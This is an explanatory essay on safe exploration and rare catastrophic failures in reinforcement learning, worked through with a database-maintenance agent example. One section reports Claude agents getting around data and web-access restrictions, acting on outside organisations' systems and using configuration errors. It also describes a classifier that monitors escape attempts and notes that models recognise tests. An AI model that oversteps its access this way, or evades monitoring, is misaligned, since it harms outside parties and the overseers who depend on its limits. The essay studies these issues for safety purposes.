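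Compared with ordinary PPO, SafeExplorer reduced the number of falls during training by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), 43 on Ant (a simulated four-legged robot), and 21 on a simulated Unitree Go1 (a commercial four-legged robot). Its final reward was as good or better. On Ant, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions still ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. If interventions are independent, eight interventions on Ant are slightly more likely than not to include a fall.

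Daneshmand and colleagues try to minimise the number of falls rather than prevent them all. They argue that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. They ran all their experiments in simulation and do not claim that the method is ready for training real robots from scratch. The results also depend on already having a recovery controller, and on the boundary lying far enough from disaster for the controller to act in time.

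That last condition may not hold when a random failure occurs inside the safe region, because the controller can help only if recovery is still possible after the failure begins. If a joint locks while the robot is standing upright, the robot may lose its balance slowly enough for the controller to catch it, or it may fall immediately.

For the maintenance agent, a backup provides that chance. Suppose L = 2,000 and the company can restore the data after 91.3% of accidents, the same success rate as the recoveries on Ant. The fast procedure then causes a permanent loss about once in 11,500 jobs, and its average value is

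1.2 − 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.087 = 1.026

before the cost of restoring data. This is slightly better than the slow procedure's 1.0, as long as each restoration costs less than about 28 slow jobs. The backup makes the fast procedure acceptable without making accidents any rarer or easier to predict. But the company has to know the success rate, and it can learn that rate cheaply by practising restorations on copies.

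### Exploration that the safety rules prevent or hide

All these methods leave some states unexplored by design. An agent that grows a safe set never reaches safe states that are accessible only through unsafe ones, or any state from which it could not return. CoLSafe-MDP also discards states once it judges them unsafe with high probability. Murali and colleagues prove that the final policy is nearly optimal, but only among policies that stay within safe, reachable states. SafeExplorer's agent never practises outside the largest region the designer allows.

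These limits are often worth having, but a mistaken one can last as long as the rule that imposes it. If L is 50 and a rule bars the fast procedure, the company gives up 0.15 on every job, and its records will never show the loss. The hot stove effect has the same result, but it requires a bad experience first.

A safety filter checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks or replaces those that appear dangerous. Filters can make an agent look as if it is exploring when it is not. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes the fast procedure for 500 of its next 1,000 jobs, and a filter replaces 480 of those proposals with the slow procedure. In a log of proposals, the agent appears to divide its trials evenly between the two procedures, but it carried out only 20 fast jobs. If all 20 were free of accidents, the 95% upper bound on the fast procedure's accident rate is 1 in 7. Someone who mistook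 the 500 proposals for completed jobs would calculate 1 in 167.

The 20 jobs are also a selected group. If the filter allows the fast procedure only on small, recently created databases, the record provides little information about large or old ones.

The agent's own estimates can go wrong in the same way. Thananjeyan and colleagues record what happened during a rescue under the action the agent had proposed. Daneshmand and colleagues accept that this is consistent with the learning method used there, which treats the rescue as part of the environment. The maintenance agent would then average 480 payoffs of 1.0 from slow jobs with 20 payoffs of 1.2 from fast ones. The result, 1.008, is the right value for proposing the fast procedure while the filter is on, but it would be a poor guide if somebody turned the filter off, because it almost entirely measures the slow procedure.

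A clean safety record under a filter therefore reflects both the agent and the filter. Daneshmand and colleagues distinguish the share of time that the robot spends outside the safe region with the recovery controller active from the share it would spend there without the controller. Only the first is observed during training. They prove that the gap between the agent's performance with and without the controller narrows as the safe region grows, but they expect the controller to stay active after training. If a company removes a filter because it rarely intervenes, it deploys the agent in a configuration that nobody has tested.

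When the filter intervenes less often over time, the agent may have learned to handle difficult jobs, or it may have learned to avoid anything that triggers the filter. In SOOPER, ending simulated runs at the switch encourages avoidance, while the bonus for uncertain situations discourages it. With a filter but no such bonus, the agent will probably explore less near the boundary, where information about safety is most valuable.

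The company should log the action the agent proposed, the action that actually ran, and the reason for any replacement, then count trials by the action that ran. It can also test a sample of the proposals that the filter blocked on a copy of the database. If most of them turn out to be harmless, the filter is too strict, and if the copy loses data, the engineers have found a failure without losing real data.

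### Choosing where to explore

An agent can explore in a simulator, on an isolated test system or on the live system. Failures in a simulator do no real damage. Daneshmand and colleagues note that recent walking controllers have learned from hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes, which would have wrecked real robots. Replaying past jobs with simulated tools, as OpenAI did, has the same advantage. But a simulator can leave out dangers that nobody knows about. When Wendl and colleagues train a trusted policy in simulation, they allow for this by assuming a limit on how much the simulator can differ from reality. That limit has the same role as the rover's slope limit, and someone has to justify it.

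An isolated test system, such as the copy of the database, runs the real software without a connection to anything outside. It is the best place to look for the 1-in-1,000 accident, but somebody has to check that it is isolated.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes how agents running Claude models acted on real systems that belonged to other organisations. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

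Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Some of the behaviour occurred in internal use rather than in tests, and the report gives no rate that a company could apply to its own agents. But it does show that testing an agent with internet access can affect people outside the test.

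Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the measure will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Cutting access removes the danger to outsiders, but it also prevents the evaluations from measuring how an agent behaves on the live web. Tests of web use then need copies of websites, which bring back the problems of simulation.

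Isolation can also fail through ordinary setup mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through records of recent internal evaluations. Anthropic found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own isolated test environment to reach outside resources. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

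Anthropic also runs a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. As with other safety filters, a task it ends early shows what the agent attempted but not what would have followed, so a tester should count it as neither a clean trial nor a completed failure.

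The maintenance company can check that its test environment is isolated before the first trial. The copied database may still contain passwords for the live one, or a scheduled job may write the test results to the real backup server. The engineers can look for these links by running a harmless program that tries to reach every outside system the agent might use. If the program reaches any of them, the company has to weigh the harm the agent could do there against what it would learn from the trials.

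Some conditions exist only on the live system, so the agent eventually has to explore there or stop exploring. The company can then limit how much one accident can destroy, even if it can't make accidents rarer. It might let the agent alter only one table per job, or start it on databases whose loss would do little harm.

Suppose an accident on these databases costs 50, compared with 2,000 elsewhere, and the company runs 30,000 fast jobs on them. If the procedure has the 1-in-1,000 flaw, about 30 accidents will cost 1,500, but the jobs will still earn 4,500 more than the slow procedure would have. The company would have a 95% chance of discovering the flaw within the first 3,000 jobs. If all 30,000 jobs finish without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 1 in 10,000, which is low enough to use the fast procedure where an accident costs 2,000.

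The trials are therefore worth running whether or not the flaw exists. They also help protect the valuable databases, provided the less valuable ones contain whatever causes the accident. Losing the newest databases may do the least harm, but they may also have no files in the old format.

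## Training an agent on disasters it seldom meets

Even if trials on cheap databases do produce an accident, the agent may learn very little from it. Developers often train language-model agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of its group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For N attempts that each succeed with probability p, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the chance of this as

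p^N + (1 − p)^N

If an agent fails once in 10,000 attempts, about 1 in 625 groups of 16 attempts will include a failure. A training run of 100,000 attempts has 6,250 such groups, so about ten of them include a failure. Using larger groups doesn't raise that number. About 1 in 40 groups of 256 would include a failure, but the same run has only 390 groups of that size, which again gives about ten.

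These figures apply when all tasks are equally risky. If the agent instead fails 10% of the time on 1 task in 1,000 and never on the others, about 1 group in 1,200 includes a failure, but 81% of the groups on the risky tasks do. An engineer who can identify the risky tasks can get the missing examples by running those tasks repeatedly.

### When accident-free groups favour the riskier action

The maintenance agent's fast procedure earns slightly more than the slow one when nothing goes wrong, so accident-free groups push the agent towards it. Suppose L = 2,000 and the agent uses the fast procedure in eight of 16 attempts. The total advantage of those eight attempts shows whether a group pushes the agent towards the fast procedure or away from it. The last column uses the original form of GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Sample-Efficient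 Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula.

| Group | Share of groups | Push towards the fast procedure | Push after the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 99.2% | +0.8 | +8.0 |
| One accident | 0.8% | −999 | −2.1 |
| Average | | −7.2 | +7.9 |

Without the division, the rare accident outweighs everything else and the average update is correct. Dividing keeps the advantage of one bad attempt among 16 from ever falling below −√15, or about −3.9, so the agent learns to prefer the fast procedure whether the loss L is 2,000 or 2,000,000.

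Leaving out the division solves only part of the problem. There is a 45% chance that the first 100 groups contain no accident, and by then the agent may have almost stopped using the slow procedure. Once all 16 attempts in a group use the fast procedure, their advantages add up to zero, so even an accident doesn't push the agent back towards the slow one.

### What experiments on rare successes show

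Two recent experiments measured how rarity affects this kind of training, though both concern rare successes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles such as opening a locked chest. With most chests, the key works on 80% of tries, but with some it never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. If the key can't open 5% of chests, two failures raise the probability that the chest is one of them to 57%, and switching tools becomes the better choice.

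Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers set how often the models switched at that point. They used this rate to calculate how many groups in a run should contain at least one attempt in which the model switched and won. Across 400 runs, a model had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35. The chance was about one in ten with ten groups and nine in ten with 80. In most runs, the model learned to switch for all nine puzzle rules or for none. When switching was so rare that no model learned it with the original number of attempts, models given four or eight times as many attempts learned it in 15 of 20 runs.

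Gou and colleagues used a simpler task, in which a model presses three coloured buttons in a row and earns a reward only if the sequence matches a hidden passcode. The model strongly favoured two of the 18 possible sequences. When one of those two was the passcode, training with groups of 16 attempts raised its success rate from 60% to 100% within eight updates. When the passcode was a sequence the model didn't favour, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate was still zero after eight updates. If the model had been equally likely to pick each sequence, only about one in 2 million groups of 256 would have missed the passcode. The two runs illustrate the problem, but they differed in both passcode and group size, so they don't measure the effect of either.

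Learning from rare failures also requires mixed results within a group. An agent can't learn about a failure on a path it never takes, however large the groups are, and later training may lead it onto that path.

The threshold of 35 groups doesn't apply directly to rare disasters. Even in their own puzzles, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it changed with the learning rate and other settings. Learning from failures also differs from learning from successes, because rewarding successes gives the model more examples as it improves, while penalising failures makes them rarer until the examples run out. A model that hasn't learned to use the hammer is easy to spot because it keeps losing games, but an agent that still fails once in 10,000 attempts has an almost perfect training score.

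Precautions resemble the experiments more closely. Backing up a database before changing it adds a little work to every job and helps only when something goes wrong, so successes that depend on the backup are rare. When the puzzle models failed to learn the rare switch, training reduced its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. In the same way, training could remove an agent's tendency to make occasional backups.

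### Making disasters frequent in a simulator

*FIRE* (2022) trains an agent to prepare for rare server failures in a system where services move between servers. If servers failed in training only as often as they do in reality, the agent might learn to save storage by not keeping backups. *FIRE* therefore makes failures more frequent in a simulator and corrects for the change with importance sampling.

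The approach goes back to Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. Their method estimates V(s), the total future reward an agent can expect from state s under a fixed policy. Let ε be the true probability of the rare event and ε̂ its probability in the simulator. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the basic update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [w × (r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

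where α sets how far one observation moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. The weight w is ε/ε̂ if the rare event happened and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it didn't. The full algorithm also updates states that the agent visited shortly before.

Suppose a simulator destroys data in half of all fast jobs instead of 1 in 1,000. With L = 2,000, an accident has a reward of −1,998.8 and a weight of 0.002, so it counts as −4.0. A clean job has a reward of 1.2 and a weight of 1.998, so it counts as 2.4. The average is −0.8, the fast procedure's true value. After 20 simulated jobs, the agent has a 99% chance of correctly ranking the fast procedure below the slow one, compared with 2% after 20 ordinary jobs.

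Weighting the simulated jobs to correct for the extra accidents is as important as adding the accidents. If L were 50 and the agent learned from these jobs without weights, it would value the fast procedure at −23.8 instead of 1.15 and wrongly avoid it.

Frank and colleagues also adjust ε̂ during learning, so that rare events appear in proportion to their effect on the estimated value. In the example with L = 2,000, the simulator would eventually cause an accident in about 62% of fast jobs. The method compared favorably with ordinary learning on randomly generated problems and on a large network-planning task.

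The engineers have to know in advance which states count as disasters and how likely they are. If they put the accident rate at 1 in 20,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the fast procedure will have a value of 1.1 in the simulator and the agent will choose it. The mistake would appear only in live work, as accidents at 20 times the expected rate.

Frank and colleagues also assume that the event doesn't depend on the agent's current action, as when a gust of wind topples a robot. The maintenance agent's accidents, however, depend on the procedure it chooses. The engineers could allow for this by treating "a fast job has started" as a state with its own accident probability.

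*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes some of these requirements. The method alternates between updating the policy with weighted results and changing simulator settings, such as wind speed, to make the next policy updates less noisy. Rare conditions that strongly affect the reward make those updates noisy, so the method tends to simulate those conditions more often, without anyone having to specify beforehand which ones matter.

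Ciosek and Whiteson tested this on a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the landscape and multiplied the penalties by 1,000. Their method did substantially better than the same policy updates run without the adjusted simulator.

A few hundred ordinary episodes will usually include an event with a probability of 1%, but probably not one with a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the rarer event never appears, the method has no data for favouring the settings that cause it. If the simulator leaves out the disaster altogether, both the policy and the simulator's settings can appear to have converged while the danger remains.

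In *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2021) first train a threat function, which estimates the danger of each action in each state, on a simulator that produces dangerous events unusually often. They then train a policy to seek reward using only the actions that the threat function rates as safe. They report better results than classical methods on several tasks, including navigation among moving obstacles.

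The threat function is trained on examples of what leads to a disaster, unlike a warning system trained on a record with no disasters. To look for disasters that the simulator left out, the company can check how the function rated the situation before each near miss on the live system. A low rating would mean the function had missed that danger.

### Remembering disasters

Agents can also forget a danger they once knew. In 2016, Zachary Lipton and colleagues found that agents using neural networks to estimate values periodically return to catastrophic states after forgetting them. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, and training on other experience gradually overwrites what the network learned about it.

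Storing past experience helps an agent learn about rare accidents only if training samples those accidents often enough. Suppose an agent's memory holds 1,000,000 steps, ten of which are accidents. If each training batch draws 32 steps at random, only about 1 batch in 3,100 contains an accident.

Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear. A separate danger model learns to estimate the chance that a state will soon lead to a catastrophe. The agent then learns from the target

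reward + γ × best estimated value of the next state − λ × danger of the next state

where λ sets the strength of the fear. The penalty remains in force after the agent's own value estimates have forgotten the disaster, provided the danger model keeps training on stored examples.

The agent must already have had some catastrophes, and somebody must specify which events count and how many steps before them to treat as dangerous. For the maintenance agent, the engineers also need some idea of L, the size of the loss, to set λ sensibly. If nothing distinguishes the jobs that end in data loss, an accurate danger model will give every fast job a danger of 0.001. When the agent has forgotten the accident and values the fast procedure at 1.2, the penalty changes its choice only if λ is above 200, which is also the value of L at which the two procedures break even.

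If λ is too low or the warning comes too late, accidents will return after a long period without them. Setting λ too high or applying the warning to too many states will make the agent avoid harmless situations and reduce its reward.

A language-model agent can instead keep a written record of its failures in its prompt, but the benefit disappears when the record is removed. Gou and colleagues train the information into the model. A copy of the model that can read the record chooses an action at each recorded step, and the model learns to choose the same action without the record. The training requires no further attempts in the real environment, so the agent doesn't have to repeat an accident to learn from it.

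The model solved 5.3% of 749 software tasks at first, 76.4% with the record of its earlier attempts, and 51.4% without the record after this training. A model trained directly on the recorded attempts solved only 8.0%. In one detective game, the trained model avoided a restaurant because it had died there in earlier attempts. This shows that a model can remember a specific danger, but not how reliably. After each round of training, the company should test for forgetting by returning the agent to the recorded dangers on a copy of the system.

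### Practising where catastrophes do no harm

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a bandit problem in which the agent can learn from catastrophes during a training phase where they do no harm. The maintenance agent could go through that phase on the isolated copy of the database.

How much this protects the live system depends on how closely the practice jobs match the real ones. Suppose the agent behaves the same way in both settings, and no kind of job is more than c times as common in live work as in practice. Then

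live failure rate ≤ c × practice failure rate

After 30,000 practice jobs without a failure under a fixed policy, the 95% upper bound on the practice failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If c is 5, the bound for live work rises to 1 in 2,000. With L = 2,000, the company would need 150,000 such jobs to show that the fast procedure is better. If a kind of job never appears among the practice jobs, no number of them gives a bound for live work.

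The engineers therefore need to know that the practice jobs include the cause of the disaster, but not what that cause is. They can partly check this before anything goes wrong by searching the live logs for file formats, customers or commands that practice didn't cover. The assumption that the agent behaves the same way in practice and live jobs is harder to check, because some models recognise ordinary tests almost every time. Different choices on matched practice and live jobs would be a warning sign.

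### Giving more weight to the worst cases

Another approach changes the agent's objective to minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst cases, taken as a set percentage of all cases. At the 99% level, CVaR covers only the worst 1%, so the agent ignores how well the other 99% turn out.

With L = 2,000, accidents make up a tenth of the worst 1% of fast jobs. If a gain counts as a negative loss, the fast procedure's CVaR is

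0.1 × 1,998.8 + 0.9 × (−1.2) = 198.8

The slow procedure's CVaR is −1.0, so an agent that maximises CVaR should choose it. CVaR at this level favours the slow procedure whenever L is above 2, although the fast one is better on average until L reaches 200. If L is 50, an operator who chooses this objective gives up 0.15 per job on average.

Estimation is the larger problem, because only ten of 1,000 observations fall in the worst 1%, and only one falls in the worst 0.1%. For the fast procedure, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many accidents are in the sample.

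| Accidents in 1,000 fast jobs | Chance | Estimated CVaR at the 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −1.2 |
| 1 | 37% | 198.8 |
| 2 | 18% | 398.8 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 598.8 or more |

In more than a third of samples, the fast procedure therefore looks better even to an agent that cares only about the worst cases.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use extreme value theory to get more information from the same sample. They choose a threshold u below the extreme losses of interest, fit a curve to all the losses above it, and extend the curve. The fitted curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a higher ξ means that very large losses are more common. The estimate is

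CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

where s is the share of losses above u divided by the share that CVaR covers. If ξ is 0, this becomes u + σ × (1 + ln s).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 losses exceed 10, by an average of 5, and the engineers want the average of the worst 0.1%. Then s is 0.1/0.001 = 100. If ξ is 0, σ is 5 and the estimate is 38. If ξ is 0.4 and the average excess is still 5, the estimate rises to 81. The method uses 100 losses instead of one, but the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

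Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on hedging. A simulated trader had sold an option and adjusted its shareholding daily for 63 days to offset possible losses. Share prices occasionally jumped. They trained two neural networks to minimise CVaR at the 99.9% level, one with the fitted curve and one with the ordinary estimate.

On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the networks performed almost identically, each with an average loss of −1.31. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of outcomes, the average loss was 17.49 with the ordinary estimate and 10.03 with the fitted curve. The largest loss fell from 114.27 to 84.36. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that these improvements don't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. An improvement of 7.46 in 1 case in 1,000 changes the overall average by less than 0.01.

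Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, the method works only if the most extreme cases follow the same pattern as the milder ones in the sample. If 1,000 fast jobs all yield 1.2, there are no larger losses to fit. When a statistical test finds no suitable threshold, the method uses the ordinary estimate instead, and if this happens often, the method probably isn't helping. Passing the test doesn't prove that the curve fits the most extreme losses, and engineers would discover a bad fit only when those losses exceeded the forecasts.

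### Starting from a safe policy

Even an accurate estimate of the danger can lead to unstable training. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, study problems that minimise

average loss + γ × extreme risk

where γ is now a weight that makes a very small risk count as much as the average loss. Their work covers optimisation in general, not reinforcement learning specifically. The difficulty is that the weighted risk can change enormously between a dangerous solution and a safe one.

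In one of their examples, the goal is to find the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1 in 100,000. That level is about 4.26. The objective's slope is about −50,000 at a starting guess of 0 but close to 1 far above the answer. With a step size of 0.0001, the first update jumps to about 5. Each later update moves back by less than 0.0001, so returning to the answer takes more than 7,000 steps. A larger step size makes the first update overshoot further, and a much smaller one makes progress very slow near the answer.

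Lam and Meesena start from a point where the extreme risk is already about as low as at the best solution, or lower. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, combining this safe start with efficient importance sampling keeps the number of samples manageable as the disaster becomes rarer. They also construct problems in which the number of samples grows exponentially if either is missing.

The first of three tests was to estimate the loss that a portfolio would exceed with a probability of 1 in 100,000. With importance sampling and a suitable step size, training converged reliably from safe starts but failed from unsafe ones. Without importance sampling, it failed from every start.

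The second test was to find the mix of ten assets with the lowest CVaR. With both a safe start and importance sampling, 98% to 100% of runs succeeded at two of the six step sizes. No run succeeded at the other four step sizes, and none succeeded at any step size without both techniques.

In the third test, Lam and Meesena trained a classifier to recognise gamma rays in telescope data. They wanted it to be more than 80% accurate and to keep at least 99% of its correct answers when they added random noise to the data. The unsafe start was a classifier that was 84.5% accurate but kept only 64.6% of its correct answers with noise added. For the safe start, they altered this classifier to give the same answer nearly every time, which made it less accurate but very stable. Standard gradient descent reached both goals only from the safe start. Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step size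 for each parameter, also reached them from the unsafe start, so a safe start isn't always necessary in practice.

To use this approach, an engineer needs to know at least one solution with a low risk of disaster. If the approach failed, the model's parameters would make huge jumps during training, or training would make almost no progress. The maintenance company already has a low-risk solution, the slow procedure. It could start with an agent that mostly uses that procedure, then let the agent learn when the fast one is worth using. The agent must still use the fast procedure occasionally in training, since GRPO can't reinforce an action that never appears in a group.

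Whichever remedy the company uses, it should leave some known causes of data loss out of training and test the agent on them afterwards. If the agent avoids the accidents it trained on but still destroys data in these tests, it has learned to recognise particular causes rather than to take general precautions. It would then probably also destroy data when it encountered a cause the company doesn't know about.

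## Deciding where one mistake is final

An agent can learn from a disaster only if it is still working afterwards. Suppose a data loss now closes the maintenance company, so no later gain can make up for it. If the fast procedure destroys data once in 1,000 jobs, the chance that the company survives n fast jobs is 0.999^n, which falls to about half after 693 jobs.

The fast procedure earns 1.2 per job until the accident. If the company plans T jobs and uses the fast procedure for all of them, it earns an average total of

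1.2 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999^(T − 1)) = 1,200 × (1 − 0.999^T)

With the slow procedure it earns T.

| Planned jobs | Chance of no accident with the fast procedure | Average total, fast | Total, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 114 | 100 |
| 377 | 69% | 377 | 377 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 759 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1,200 | 10,000 |

In this calculation, the accident does no direct damage, and the only loss is V, the value of the jobs that would have followed. The fast procedure is better for the next job only if V is below 200, the same break-even point as for L. An agent that planned perfectly would therefore use the slow procedure until about 180 jobs remained, then switch to the fast one.

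The average is still a usable guide here, as long as it includes the future value lost when a company closes. It becomes misleading when gains compound, because it can grow without limit even though every company that keeps taking fast jobs will eventually close. Suppose each fast job raises the company's value by 1%, while slow jobs leave it unchanged. After 1,000 fast jobs, the average value across many such companies, counting the closed ones as zero, is about 7,700 times what they started with, although 63% of them have closed. After 10,000 fast jobs, the average is far larger still, but only about 1 company in 22,000 remains open.

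Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return over many agents, which may differ from what any one of them gets. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this problem in processes that are not ergodic, where one agent's average over a long time differs from the average over many agents at a single moment. In one of the paper's examples, agents following the policy with the highest expected return ended up with almost nothing.

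Using the dangerous option less often only delays ruin. If the agent uses the fast procedure for 1% of its jobs, the company's chance of survival falls to one half after about 69,300 jobs instead of 693. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies a bandit agent that must stop when its budget runs out, and notes that if every option alone leads to certain ruin, so does any way of switching between them. The maintenance agent has a safe option, but the company keeps a lasting chance of survival only if the total number of fast jobs is limited. With a lifetime cap of 100 fast jobs, that chance is 90%.

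### How the threat of ruin changes what an agent prefers

An agent that maximises its total reward can become either timid or reckless when it is close to ruin. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards add to or subtract from a budget and who must stop when it reaches zero. Such an agent can't lose more than it has left, so it ignores any damage beyond that.

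In one example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's remaining goodwill. The assistant has one round left, a budget of 10 and three possible replies.

| Reply | Effect on goodwill | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

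The assistant counts both −20 and −100 as −10, so it picks the very detailed answer, the only one that risks a loss of 100. With the same low budget but many rounds left, it would ask for more detail and build up goodwill slowly. With a large enough budget, it would give the moderate answer, which has the highest true average.

A heavier penalty doesn't change the assistant's choice, because it would still count the loss as 10 even if the worst outcome were −1,000,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer has to reward a safe alternative instead, and that this is sure to work only if some action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. Here, asking for more detail would have to be worth more than 9. The assistant would then avoid the loss of 100, but it would also ask for detail when a moderate answer would have served the user better on average.

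These results describe incentives, because the model assumes that the agent knows every probability and plans perfectly. They still suggest checking whether practice runs in training end at the first accident and whether the agent receives only a small fixed penalty. If both are true, the agent has the same limited liability as the assistant, and it may take its greatest risks near the end of a run.

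*Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds an adjustable penalty for ruin. Over 500 rounds, more agents survived as the penalty increased, until further increases made little difference. No setting maximises both the share of survivors and the average final budget, so someone has to decide how much return to give up for survival.

### Why an agent that must find the best option meets every trap

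The agents in those examples know the odds, but an agent that has to learn them faces a harder problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) state this problem as a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. This is a weak demand, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from inside the trap.

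The argument can be told with the fast procedure:

1. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to use the fast procedure but uses it exactly 50 times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves just like the real one, except that the 51st use brings the highest possible reward for ever. A computer could simulate it, so the guarantee must hold there too.
3. The agent never makes the 51st attempt, so it sees the same things and acts the same way in both environments.
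4. In the second environment, it passes up the highest possible reward for ever. Its shortfall never shrinks to zero, which breaks the guarantee.
5. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore use the fast procedure infinitely often. The same holds for every other course of action that a computer could carry out, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
6. If one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero.

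Step 4 assumes that nothing in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Otherwise the agent could find such a reward and safely stop exploring. Step 6 assumes that the danger remains within the agent's reach. Under the full theorem, therefore, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world would normally have that ability. However, the theorem applies to any event, and the term is misleading when the event is the loss of a database. If the company withdraws the agent's permission to delete records, the agent can no longer cause the loss, as the company intended.

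The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, but it gives designers of agents in dangerous environments a reason not to promise success in every conceivable world. Nobody needs a maintenance agent to meet that standard. An ideal Bayesian agent weighs what it might gain from each experiment against what it might lose, and it has no such guarantee. In one example, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a new action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, if that date ever comes. The agent starts with a 50% belief that it never will. Trying the new action at once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is about 1%, and the agent never tries it again, accepting that it may be wrong.

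*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dilemma to a single choice between two untried actions. One leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Theorists have avoided the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, by giving the agent enough prior knowledge, or by letting it ask for help.

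### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that treats its uncertainty as a reason not to act. The agent holds many models of the world and updates their probabilities. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It can also let a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) choose the action, which it does when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every option's worst result is zero.

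Suppose the maintenance agent has two models and gives a 5% probability to the one in which the fast procedure has the 1-in-1,000 flaw. With β at 90%, it considers only the model without the flaw and uses the fast procedure. With β at 99%, it considers both and uses the slow one. If the mentor then ran about 1,650 fast jobs without an accident, the probability of the flaw would fall below 1% and the agent with β at 99% would switch to the fast procedure.

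Some models of disaster can't be worn down in this way. Consider a model that matches the real world exactly until somebody first runs a certain command, after which all reward is zero for ever. No experience without that command counts against the model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and leaves the command alone unless the mentor runs it first. Cohen and Hutter prove this for a very wide class of events, including ones that nobody thought to define as dangerous. The probability that the agent never sets such a precedent itself is at least

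1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the disaster model at the start. If w is 1 in 10,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.9999%.

The theorem concerns events determined by the history so far and the agent's next action. It can keep the agent from being the first to use the fast procedure on a live database. But once the mentor has used the procedure, the theorem doesn't rule out a data loss, because the loss would be a chance result of an action that has a precedent.

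A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to favour the better one. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. But Cohen and Hutter can't say how long that takes, and the calculation is feasible only with very simple sets of models. They also cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

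### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in any round. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If each round carries a 0.1% risk, the average payoff stays at 99.9% however many rounds there are, but the product approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds, T, increases. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

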